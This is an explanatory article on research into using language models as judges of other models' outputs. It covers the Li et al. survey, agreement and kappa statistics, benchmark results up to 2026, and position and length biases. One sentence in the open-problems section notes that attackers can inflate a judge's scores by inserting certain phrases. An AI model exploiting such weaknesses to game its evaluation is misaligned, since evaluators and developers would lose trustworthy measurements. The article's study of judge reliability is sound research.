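# "From Generation to Judgment": the 2024 survey of LLM-as-a-judge research

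## What the survey is and how it classifies LLM judges

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to write replies to prompts. LLM-as-a-judge is the use of an LLM to assess outputs, most often the answers of other language models, by scoring them, ranking them or picking the best. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research on this practice and proposes a way to classify it. Its thirteen authors, who work at six American universities, posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 25 November 2024. They finished a heavy revision in September 2025 and presented the published version, *From Generation to Judgment* (2025), that November at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing.

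### Why researchers turned to language models as judges

Anyone who builds a system that writes text needs some way to tell whether the text is good. In translation and summarisation, researchers long relied on formulas that count shared words. A person writes a reference text, and the formula measures how far the system's output overlaps with it. BLEU, the standard measure for machine translation, compares word sequences of several lengths, usually one to four words. For each length n it takes a precision Pₙ, the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and combines the precisions like this:

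BLEU = b · exp(Σ βₙ log Pₙ)

The βₙ are weights, usually equal, and b is a penalty for very short outputs. Because the score in effect multiplies the precisions, a single Pₙ of zero makes the whole score zero unless the user adds a smoothing term. ROUGE, the usual measure for summaries, is a family of similar counts. One of them measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

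Both measures assume that a good output resembles the reference, an assumption that easily fails in conversation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. One friend asks another what to do tonight, and the other suggests a film. In the reference reply, the first friend turns the film down and wants to do something active. A chatbot replies instead that it would love to go, and that the film about Turing is out. This answer is sensible, but its BLEU score is 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

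The example is typical. When Liu and colleagues compared the formulas with people's ratings of replies to Twitter conversations, four-word BLEU had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the ratings and ROUGE had one of 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system, the figures were 0.12 and 0.05, neither distinguishable from zero. Two randomly chosen halves of the raters correlated with each other at about 0.95, so disagreement among raters does not explain the low figures. Later measures compare numerical representations of meaning instead of the words themselves. Li and colleagues say these are more flexible but still miss qualities such as helpfulness.

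People can judge helpfulness, but their ratings are slow and expensive to collect in quantity, as Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) note in *JudgeBench*, and on hard problems crowd workers may simply favour the longer or more plausible answer. An LLM can work from the same written instructions as a human rater and needs no reference text. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) accept that using LLMs drastically reduces the effort, but point out that companies retrain or retire their closed models at will, after which nobody can repeat the evaluation.

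### The definition, and one question worked through it

Li and colleagues define judging with a single expression:

R = J(C₁, ..., Cₙ)

J is the judge, each C is a candidate output to be assessed, and R is the result. The number of candidates, n, determines the input format. Judging is pointwise when n = 1, pairwise when n = 2, and listwise when n is greater than 2.

The expression omits the question the candidates answer, the marking instructions and any reference answer. A real judge's prompt contains at least some of these, so J has to stand for the model together with its prompt. Under this definition, two teams that use the same model with different instructions are using different judges.

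The result R takes one of three forms. A score assigns a number to each candidate (R = {C₁: S₁, ..., Cₙ: Sₙ}). A ranking puts the candidates in order (R = {Cᵢ > ... > Cⱼ}). A selection picks one or more candidates, which the survey writes as R = {Cᵢ, ..., Cⱼ} > {C₁, ..., Cₙ}. The right-hand side of that last expression includes the chosen candidates too, but it presumably means that the judge prefers them to the rest.

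Suppose three models answer the question "Why does the Moon have phases?" Candidate A attributes the phases to the Earth's shadow, which is wrong. Candidate B correctly explains, in one sentence, that we see a changing portion of the Moon's sunlit half as the Moon orbits the Earth. Candidate C gives the same explanation and adds that the cycle takes about 29.5 days.

A pointwise judge, which reads each answer in a separate call, might score A at 2 out of 10, B at 8 and C at 9. A listwise judge, which sees all three in one prompt, might return the ranking C > B > A. A judge asked to select answers returns only C if a product can show just one, or B and C if the aim is to remove errors from a dataset.

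Scores carry more information than rankings, and rankings carry more than selections. Sorting the scores gives a ranking, and keeping only the candidates above a cutoff gives a selection, but neither step can be reversed. The ranking C > B > A doesn't show that B and C are nearly equal, or that A is false. A ranking also has a top candidate even when every candidate is bad.

Pairwise judging can also produce a ranking by comparing every candidate with every other. That takes three comparisons for the Moon answers and 45 for ten candidates. The number doubles if the judge reads each pair in both orders, a common precaution against position bias (a judge's tendency to favour a candidate because of its place in the prompt).

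### What judges assess, and where people use them

The published version sorts the qualities that judges assess into six attributes. The first is helpfulness, meaning how useful and informative a response is. Developers mostly want helpfulness judgments as training data. A model reads two replies to the same request and picks the more helpful one, and the developers train another model to favor replies like those picked.

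Safety and security covers whether a model avoids producing harmful, toxic or biased content, including when the input is hostile. The everyday use is content moderation, where the judge receives a written policy and a piece of text and decides whether the text breaks the policy.

Li and colleagues define reliability as faithfulness to sources that a reader can check, along with a proper expression of uncertainty. One of their examples is FactScore, a 2023 method that splits a long text into single claims, retrieves matching passages from Wikipedia and checks each claim against them. Relevance is how well a response fits the query, topic or task. The example comes from web search, where one team found that LLMs predict what searchers prefer about as well as human labellers do.

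Logic is the coherence and correctness of the steps in an argument, regardless of whether the facts it starts from are true. A judge can mark each step of a mathematical solution this way, so that a bad derivation is detected even if it happens to reach the right answer. Overall quality is a single verdict on the whole response. In summarisation and translation, researchers often ask the judge for this verdict directly. In other tasks, some researchers average the marks for separate attributes, and others show the judge those marks and ask for an overall one.

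The attributes overlap a good deal. A false answer to a medical question is unreliable, unhelpful and possibly unsafe, and the survey gives no rule for classifying it. The distinction still matters in practice, since Bavaresco and colleagues found no model that was the best judge of every property they tested.

Li and colleagues group the uses of judges into four applications:

- Evaluation, the original one, means measuring how good a model's outputs are, for instance to compare two chatbots.
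- Alignment means training a model to behave as people want. The judge's preferences stand in for human ones, and the judge may be a larger model or the very model in training.
- Retrieval means finding documents. The judge orders them by relevance to a query, or throws out useless passages before a model writes an answer from the remainder.
- Reasoning covers judgments that a system makes while it works on a problem. The judge may score partial solutions so that a search can drop the poor ones early, or choose which external tool to call.

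If an LLM judge makes a mistake during evaluation, the result is a wrong picture of an existing model, whereas in alignment the mistake goes into the training of the next one.

A separate branch of the scheme divides methods into training a model to judge and prompting an existing model to do so.

### What changed between the two versions

| | First version (November 2024) | Published version (September 2025) |
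|---|---|---|
| Organising questions | What, how and where to judge | What to judge, how to judge, how to benchmark |
| Attributes | Helpfulness, harmlessness, reliability, relevance, feasibility, overall quality | Helpfulness, safety and security, reliability, relevance, logic, overall quality |
| Applications | A full chapter | A shorter treatment, with details in an appendix |
| Open problems | Bias and vulnerability; dynamic and complex judgment; self-judging; human-LLM co-judgment | Bias and vulnerability; dynamic and complex judgment; scaling judgment at inference time; human-LLM co-judgment |

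One of the first version's three organising questions was "where to judge", which covered applications. The published version replaces it with the question of how to benchmark, meaning how to test the judges themselves against reference labels. The first version also had a chapter on such tests, but it wasn't part of the organising questions.

Li and colleagues renamed two attributes in the published version. "Harmlessness" became "safety and security", which is close to a relabelling but adds resistance to attack. "Feasibility" became "logic", which is narrower. Under feasibility, they had collected judgments about whether a next step or action was sensible, including which programming interface to call and which of several models should handle a query. Choosing an interface has little to do with the coherence of an argument, and in the published version that work is under the reasoning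 application instead of among the attributes.

Three open problems appear in both versions. The first is bias and vulnerability. Judges tend to respond to things other than quality, such as a candidate's length, and attackers can easily exploit them by adding certain phrases that raise the score of almost any answer. The second, dynamic and complex judgment, means replacing the single fixed prompt with a procedure that adapts. A judge might act as an examiner who asks harder follow-up questions after good answers, or assess a debate between two models. The third, human-LLM co-judgment, means sharing the work with people, and Li and colleagues found few studies of it. In one, the researchers measured how much a judge's verdicts varied when the candidates' order changed, and sent the unstable cases to a human.

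The published version no longer lists self-judging, in which models assess their own outputs, as an open problem. In 2024, Li and colleagues described it as circular, because developers need sound judges to build strong models but need strong models to get sound judges. The published version still includes self-judging as an alignment technique, but replaces it among the open problems with scaling judgment at inference time. This means using more computation for each verdict, for example by letting the judge reason at length before it decides.

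### How much weight the survey can bear

Li and colleagues state no protocol and no inclusion criteria for their survey. A systematic review starts with a protocol that lists the databases searched, the search terms and the rules for including a study, so that someone else can repeat the search and see what it missed. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether a method has many entries because it works, because it is fashionable or because the authors happened to know the papers. Nor can a reader check whether unfavourable results are missing.

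The survey's table of judge benchmarks lists each test's type of data, size, source of reference labels, metrics and purpose. Its table of trained judges lists the training data, technique and underlying model. Neither table has a column for how well the judges did, and the survey doesn't pool results, as a meta-analysis would, to estimate how often judges are right. Pooling would have been hard anyway, because the benchmarks use accuracy, correlations, several agreement statistics and a few measures of their own.

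The survey discusses how well LLM judges perform only in passing. Its first version states, citing a single 2023 study, that GPT-4 judges open-ended text about as well as people do. Bavaresco and colleagues tested LLM judges on 20 datasets and found that the judges' agreement with people varied widely from task to task. The survey is a good overview of what researchers had tried by mid-2025, but it cannot establish how well LLM judges work. Its latest references date from summer 2025, so it covers no judges built on 2026 models.

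In the first version, Li and colleagues discuss some biases twice under different names. They treat "egocentric bias", where a model favours its own responses, as separate from "self-enhancement bias", where a model overrates its own outputs, and "length bias" as separate from "verbosity bias". Counting the named biases would therefore overstate how many there are.

Another survey from the same month, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu et al., 2024), organises the field around how to build a reliable judge. Gu and colleagues also propose ways to measure reliability and provide their own benchmark for doing so, whereas Li and colleagues catalogue existing benchmarks.

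Some entries in the catalogue are wrong. The published table lists JudgeBench, by Tan and colleagues, as having 70,000 items with human reference labels, scored by correlation and Cohen's kappa (agreement between two raters, corrected for chance). Their benchmark has 350 pairs of answers: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. One answer in each pair is objectively correct, and the score is accuracy. The row appears to describe JUDGE-BENCH, by Bavaresco and colleagues, which has over 70,000 items with human judgments and uses kappa for categories and rank correlation for graded ratings. In a footnote, Bavaresco and colleagues call the clash of names "unfortunate" and explain that they kept theirs because other researchers were already using it.

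The first version had a row for each benchmark but credited both to Tan and colleagues. The revision removed the row with 350 items and kept the misattributed one. Tan and colleagues designed JudgeBench for tasks where crowd workers' preferences are a poor guide to correctness, but the table presents it as a test of agreement with people.

The second error is in the reference list, where the entry for CodeJudge-Eval, a test of whether models can judge program code, gives the arXiv identifier of *R-Judge* (2024), a test of whether models notice safety risks in records of what AI agents did. The entry also names the first author as John Zhao and describes a benchmark for "evaluating code generation". According to the bibliography of *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), which has the correct details, the first author is Yuwei Zhao and the subtitle is about whether language models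 can be good judges in code understanding. The difference between generating and judging code matters because *CodeJudge-Eval* (2024) reports that some models that write correct code for a task still misjudge other people's code for the same task.

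## Studies that compare judges with people and with known answers

Li and colleagues sort judge benchmarks into four groups by purpose. General-performance benchmarks measure agreement with people across everyday tasks. Bias benchmarks, such as EvalBiasBench, measure how much irrelevant features change a verdict. Challenging-task benchmarks, such as JudgeBench, use questions that strong models often get wrong, and domain benchmarks cover a field such as law, medicine or program code. The groups overlap a little, with CALM listed under both bias and challenging tasks.

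The origin of a benchmark's labels matters more than its group when interpreting a result. Most general benchmarks use human preferences as labels, so a high score shows that the judge picks what those people would have picked, including where they were careless or swayed by style. Other benchmarks use answers that a program or an answer key can check. A judge that scores well on these can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but the score is little evidence of how well it judges tone or which of two correct explanations is clearer.

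Some studies check only a judge's overall ranking of a set of models, which they compare with an established leaderboard, usually Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. A judge can do well on this test despite making many mistakes. Suppose model X answers better than model Y on 60% of questions, and the judge is right 70% of the time whichever model's answer is better. X then wins 54% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). With enough questions, the judge will still rank X above Y, but it will understate X's lead. The ranking becomes unreliable if the judge's mistakes mostly favour one model.

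### The 2023 comparison with human preferences

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that LLM judges can stand in for people. Its MT-Bench benchmark has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. Six models, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, answered them. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

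On the opening questions, GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person agreed 85% of the time when both named a winner, compared with 81% for two people. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with visitors in 87% of the cases where both named a winner.

GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, but that doesn't make it a better judge than a person. If 90% of people prefer answer A, a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 90% of the time, while two random people agree only 82% of the time. Zheng and colleagues interpret their result as closeness to the majority view.

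The 85% also covers only the 859 of 1,343 comparisons (64%) in which GPT-4 and a person both named a winner. Agreement depended heavily on the models being compared, rising from about 70% for pairs of similar strength to nearly 100% for pairs far apart. A developer comparing this month's version of a model with last month's would get agreement at the low end of that range.

When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some people may have made a mistake in their original vote, and others may have deferred to a fluent explanation, but the study doesn't show how often each happened.

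### Pairs with one correct answer

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench to avoid relying on votes. They started from exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems that a program can mark. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and they kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. They then paired a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question. Both answers come from the same model and read alike, so style gives a judge little help.

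Automatic marking sometimes rejects a correct answer because of its formatting, so judges could match the marks by looking at formatting instead of correctness. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model mark the answers too, and dropped those where the two methods disagreed.

Each judge compares every pair twice, in opposite orders, and conflicting verdicts count as wrong. GPT-4o scored 51% with a plain prompt and 57% when told to write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% with the second prompt. A later revision of the paper adds o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering and scored 81%.

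Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's score with the plain prompt as no better than random guessing. This is a bit harsh, because a judge that flipped a coin each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs. A judge that chose consistently, but for reasons unrelated to correctness, would score 50%.

They also compared how well models judge answers with how well they solve the questions. GPT-4o solved 55% of the questions, about the same as its score as a judge. In mathematics it scored higher as a judge (75%) than as a solver (59%), but in coding it scored higher as a solver (74% against 60%). The other three models in this comparison were also better at solving the coding problems than at judging them.

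Pairs made from GPT-4o's own mistakes may be unusually hard for GPT-4o to judge. To check this, Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Sonnet scored 64% on the first set and 45% on the second. GPT-4o also did slightly worse on the second set, scoring 54%, so Sonnet's wrong answers seem to be harder to spot in general.

### Twenty-one judges in 2026

These results are now old. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges from nine companies in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, which has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. They switched off or shortened the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the figures may understate what some of these models can do.

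The table gives the exact match (the share of verdicts equal to the label) for six of the judges, with each one's rank among all 21. Norman and colleagues rank the judges by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% (1st) | 96% (2nd) | 96% (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% (2nd) | 96% (1st) | 94% (4th) |
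| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% (5th) | 66% (20th) | 89% (17th) |
| GPT-4o | 83% (8th) | 67% (18th) | 88% (18th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 83% (17th) | 87% (5th) | 92% (10th) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79% (21st) | 70% (16th) | 90% (15th) |

GPT-4o's 67% on JudgeBench isn't an improvement on the 57% that Tan and colleagues reported, because Norman and colleagues asked for only one verdict per pair and so didn't penalize a judge for contradicting itself when the order of the answers changed. Scores within Norman and colleagues' study can be compared fairly, and the rise from GPT-4o's 67% to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96% is very large. The stricter rule used by Tan and colleagues would lower Gemini's score slightly, since its verdict changed with the order on only 2% of pairs. JudgeBench has been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on some of its pairs, but either way it no longer separates the best judges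 from one another.

On MT-Bench, all 21 judges score between 79% and 85%, a range GPT-4 had already reached in 2023. Two people agree on these pairs only 81% of the time, so even a perfect judge could not score much higher. The similar scores therefore don't show that judges have stopped improving, or that a small model is nearly as good as a large one.

Judges' rankings therefore transfer badly from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B drops 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, and MiniMax M2.7 climbs 12. Eleven of the 21 judges move at least four places between at least one pair of benchmarks. Part of this movement is noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by an average of 0.6 points of kappa, which is too small a difference to be reliable with 2,391 comparisons. But Llama 3.3 70B's fall from 84% to 66% is too large to be noise. It predicts people's preferences about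 as well as the leading judges do, but is poor at telling a correct solution from a plausible wrong one.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a similar pattern with other models. No judge was best on all four datasets, and a different judge led on each of the three pairwise datasets.

### Cohen's kappa and the missing ties

Two raters who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa removes that part:

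κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if each rater kept the same proportions of labels but assigned them at random. Suppose a person and a judge compare 100 pairs. Each prefers the first answer 50 times and the second 50 times, and they agree on 85 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

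Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and they conclude that raw agreement overstates judges' skill there by 34 to 41 points. They attribute this to MT-Bench having three balanced labels (first answer, second answer, tie), which puts chance agreement (pₑ) at one third. But 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78, which is further from 0.48 than the two-label figure, so something else must account for the gap.

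Ties probably explain the gap between exact match and kappa. Norman and colleagues exclude pairs that people called ties from exact match, but don't describe doing so for kappa. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), an audit of public label sets by Chen, Chen and colleagues, reports counts that suggest about 23% of MT-Bench votes are ties. In a set of 100 pairs with 23 ties and the other 77 split evenly, a judge that never declares a tie and matches people on 85% of the 77 agrees with them on about 65 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.385, so kappa is 0.44. The judges with an exact match of 84% or 85% have kappas from 0.44 to 0.51, and calling a few ties correctly would account for the higher values. The 2023 figures also fit, since GPT-4's 66% agreement with ties included gives a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is one third.

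So the 85% and the 0.48 describe different sets of pairs. The correction for chance accounts for 15 of the 37 points between them, and ties account for the other 22. JudgeBench and RewardBench have no ties among their labels, and kappa on those benchmarks is mostly close to what the two-label formula predicts. GPT-4o's 67% on JudgeBench should give a kappa of 0.33, and Norman and colleagues report 0.31.

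A weaker version of their claim holds. Guessing between two answers scores 50%, so GPT-4o's 67% is only a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Leaving out ties also hides how badly judges predict them, but people predict each other's ties badly too. The 63% agreement between two people in 2023 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, so a judge with a kappa of 0.48 agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

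A judge's kappa is hard to interpret without the human kappa on the same data. Yang and colleagues give both for two datasets. On PandaLM, a set of general pairwise comparisons, the best judge reached 0.75 and people reached 0.92. On Judge's Verdict, a set of technical questions, the best judge's kappa was lower, at 0.62, but it exceeded the human figure of 0.56.

Kappa can also mislead when every label is the same. The standard loading program for RewardBench causes this by always putting the preferred answer first. Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, so even a flawless judge gets a kappa of 0. Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the answers to get usable figures.

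### Does agreement show that a judge measures the right thing?

A judge could match most labels by responding to something that correlates with quality, such as length, rather than to quality itself. An instrument has construct validity, a term from psychological testing, if it measures what it is meant to measure. Chen and colleagues argue that audits like Norman's can't establish construct validity because they take the labels as given.

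Chen and colleagues ran their own test of whether judges can tell when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They made small edits to the claims. Some changed only the formatting, register or order of clauses, so a sound judge should keep its verdict. Others made the claim overreach, for example by widening "this basin" to "all basins" or deleting "may". Three annotators, who did not know which sentence had been edited, decided whether each edit made the claim stronger. The researchers kept only the edits that a majority had read as intended.

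The researchers needed both harmless edits and edits that should change the verdict, because a judge that gives everything 7 out of 10 would pass any test of stability. They asked seven judges for graded scores and set each judge's cutoff so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges then kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of the latter. Judges detected edits that widened a claim more often than edits that made it more confident (38% against 26%), and they most often missed the deletion of a hedge such as "may".

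The audit of label sets also raises doubts about MT-Bench. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting, with no access to what the answers meant. These predictors reproduced 67% of MT-Bench's human votes, excluding ties, which is about halfway between guessing and the best judges' 85%. On RewardBench the figure was 62%. Its designers had kept preferred answers from being longer than rejected ones, so always choosing the shorter answer is right on 60% of pairs.

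This means that a judge could reach a good part of the agreement on MT-Bench from such features alone, without understanding the answers, but it doesn't prove that judges rely on them. Longer answers may be better on MT-Bench, or people may just prefer them, and Chen and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

There are good reasons not to extend the 32% to judges in general. The seven judges were mostly small, cheap models and included none of the leaders from Norman's study. The test covers only one quality, and on a coarse scale a judge can detect a change and still give the same score. The paper's abstract also reports a finding about prompting for accuracy that, according to the results section, the team did not measure. JudgeBench provides contrary evidence, at least for correctness. Its paired answers share a style, so a judge that scores 96% is very probably responding to whether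 they are right. No comparable result supports the judges on qualities without an answer key, such as helpfulness.

### Sharing the work with people

If judges are good on average but wrong in ways that are hard to predict, having people check some of the verdicts can help. Wang and colleagues (2023) sent people the verdicts that changed when the order of the candidate answers changed. This catches inconsistent verdicts but misses cases where a judge prefers the wrong answer in both orders.

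Li and colleagues go further and propose letting the judge select the items that people label, such as the most difficult ones. That makes sense for correcting verdicts, but it is a bad way to measure the judge's reliability, because a sample of hard cases makes the judge look less reliable than it is.

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, avoids this problem by having people label a random sample. Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 summaries. People check a random 200 and approve 74% of them, while the judge approved 81% of the same 200. The judge's approval rate was 7 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 73%. The correction works even for a biased judge, but a precise estimate requires more human labels when the judge's errors are less consistent.

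*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) aims to estimate how closely a judge's scores correlate with people's, using as few human labels as possible. Other language models first score every item, which is cheap, and the method computes how well the judge agrees with them over the whole set. It then draws 20 random samples, and people label only the one on which that agreement is closest to the overall figure.

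Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with a random sample, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In a medical example, it saved about $1,040 in experts' time. The gain depends on the assumption that a sample which is typical of how models agree with each other is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. Unell and colleagues also give up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate in exchange for a smaller expected error. Their method had a more modest advantage in determining whether a judge clears a set threshold for use, where it beat random sampling in 65% of comparisons.

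*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the disagreements between people and judges instead of settling them by majority vote. Its statistical model estimates each person's habitual errors and each judge's position bias. For every pair of answers, it gives the probability that the first is better, that the second is better, and that they tie. Pairs with a very uncertain result can go to a human reviewer. On a set of news summaries rated by three experts and five crowd workers, the model's uncertainty was higher where people disagreed.

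Zhang and colleagues also prove that labels can't reveal ties if raters had to pick a winner. A 60–40 split between two answers may equally mean that nobody saw a tie or that half the raters did and the rest split 30 to 20.

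## Controlled experiments on the biases of judges

The survey's first version names eight biases in LLM judges. They include position bias (which the survey calls order bias), egocentric bias (favouring the judge's own outputs), and length and verbosity biases, which overlap. Authority bias favours answers that appeal to seemingly authoritative sources, beauty bias favours visually appealing answers, and sentiment bias favours a positive tone. Misinformation-oversight bias is a tendency to miss factual errors.

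In the published version, Li and colleagues group the biases by which judges they affect. Any judge may have length, authority or formatting bias. Egocentric bias and preference leakage (favouring a model trained on data from the judge or a related model) depend on which model is judging which. A developer can therefore reduce those two by choosing an unrelated judge, but the new judge may have just as strong a length bias. Li and colleagues cover position bias separately, under prompting. People can also manipulate judges deliberately.

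In most experiments on bias, researchers change one feature of a candidate, hold its quality fixed and count how many verdicts change. Some verdicts change by chance, so CALM, one of the survey's bias benchmarks, also measures how often a judge repeats its verdict on an unedited prompt.

The main difficulty is holding the quality of the answers fixed. Swapping the order of two answers does this because the texts stay the same, but padding an answer can change its quality, since the extra words may help some readers and annoy others. Tests of misinformation oversight instead add an error on purpose, so a judge that keeps its verdict has failed.

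### Position bias

Suppose a judge compares a short and a long explanation of the Moon's phases twice, with the order swapped, and picks whichever comes first each time. Under the rule that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, these conflicting verdicts count as a tie. If the judge had picked the long explanation both times, it would have won. The rule stops position from deciding the winner, but a tie may mean either that the answers are equally good or that the judge is too biased to tell them apart.

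Swapping the order of the answers also gives two measures of bias. Suppose a judge reads 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the same answer both times in 70 pairs, picks whichever answer comes first in 24, and picks whichever comes second in 6. Its flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes, is 30%. The first position wins 118 of the 200 comparisons, or 59%, so the net bias, the excess over 50%, is 0.09. A judge that flips often can still have a net bias of zero if it favors each position equally often, because the flips cancel out.

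Early LLM judges often changed their verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, to 80 questions. Swapping the answers changed 46% of the verdicts, but only 5% when Vicuna-13B was compared with the much weaker Alpaca-13B. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of these pairs. Claude-v1 did so on 24% and favoured the first answer on nearly all the others.

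Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, distinguished three properties of a judge. Repetition stability is how reliably it repeats its verdict on an identical prompt. Position consistency is how often it picks the same answer after the two answers swap places. Preference fairness is how evenly its conflicting verdicts are split between the two positions. Shi and colleagues found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the answers, which fits the contrast between Wang's two comparisons.

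Many judges in 2026 are much less biased, but they differ widely. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report net biases from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Size and price don't reliably predict bias. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, while the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.013. Flips also become more common when the right answer is harder to identify. The average flip rate of the 17 judges tested for consistency rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. It rose from 8% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B, which is poor at identifying correct answers on JudgeBench, but fell from 4% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.6, which identifies nearly all of them.

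Two judges were both highly repeatable and strongly biased. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts on every run, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 with a net bias of 0.125. A judge can repeat the same bias on every run, just as a bathroom scale can always read two kilos too high, so the combination is not the paradox that Norman and colleagues call it. Running such a judge several times with the answers in the same order and taking the majority verdict therefore won't remove the bias.

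The published net bias figures need some caution. Without ties, net bias can be at most half the flip rate, or 0.15 in the example above. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate on MT-Bench is 0.189, so its net bias should be below 0.1, but the published figure is higher. The calculation may handle ties in a way that the stated formula omits, or the figure may be the whole difference between the two positions instead of half of it. Qwen's last place is probably still right, because it also has the highest flip rate of the 17 judges.

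Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reports a position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges and calls it negligible. The test used pairs of identical answers and measured bias as the share of verdicts for the first position minus the share for the second. A judge can pass by declaring a tie when the texts match, which is easier than comparing two different answers of similar quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, even though it has the second-highest net bias in Norman's study.

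### Why Claude Haiku 4.5 looks fair in one study and biased in another

On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net bias of only 0.041 and a flip rate of 12%. Zhang and colleagues gave the same model 1,000 pairs of news summaries from the SummEval dataset, showing each pair in both orders. For 794 pairs, it chose whichever summary came second both times. It chose the first both times for only one pair.

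The choice of measure explains little of this disagreement. Net bias can miss flips that cancel out, but Haiku's flip rate on MT-Bench is also low. By Norman's formula, Haiku's net bias on SummEval would be about 0.40, roughly ten times its net bias on MT-Bench.

The task could explain more. In the statistical model that Zhang and colleagues use, the log-odds that a judge prefers answer A to answer B are:

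A shown first: 2θ + 2β

A shown second: 2θ − 2β

Here θ is how much better A seems to the judge, and β is how much the judge favours the first position. Adding the two lines cancels β and subtracting them cancels θ, so swapping the answers can separate quality from position. The likelier winner changes with the order whenever |β| > |θ|. A fixed position bias therefore changes few verdicts when one answer is clearly better and many when the two are close. MT-Bench includes answers from models of very different strength, while the two summaries in each SummEval pair cover the same article and may look much more alike.

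Zhang and colleagues estimate β at about −2.35 for Haiku. At that value, Haiku would pick the second of two equally good summaries about 99% of the time if there were no ties.

Close pairs can't be the whole explanation, because other judges did better on the same summaries. GPT-4o-mini chose the second summary in both orders on 273 pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 68. The prompt may also matter. Zhang and colleagues told the judges to reply with only a letter (A, B, or C for a tie), whereas Norman's judges also gave their reasoning. The second summary was always labeled B, so swapping the summaries can't distinguish a preference for the second position from a preference for the letter B in Haiku's verdicts. Running Haiku on both datasets with both prompts, and with the labels exchanged, would separate these explanations.

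### Length, formatting and authority

Longer answers are often better, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. To separate length from quality, Zheng and colleagues added a reworded copy of the list to each of 23 answers that contained one, which made the answers longer but no more informative. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%.

Norman and colleagues used natural pairs instead and found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that verbosity bias has become a small concern, at least with the one prompt they tested. But a correlation on natural pairs doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quality. If the longer answers in a set are worse, a judge biased toward length could still show no correlation.

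The figures are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically give a judge with no length preference a correlation of 0.01 or 0.02, yet 18 of the 21 correlations are below 0.005. Some correlation would be expected, because judges match most human votes on MT-Bench, and surface features that include length predict those votes fairly well. One possible cause is the swapping. If the calculation reversed the answers in half of the comparisons but didn't reverse the length difference, most of any real effect would cancel out.

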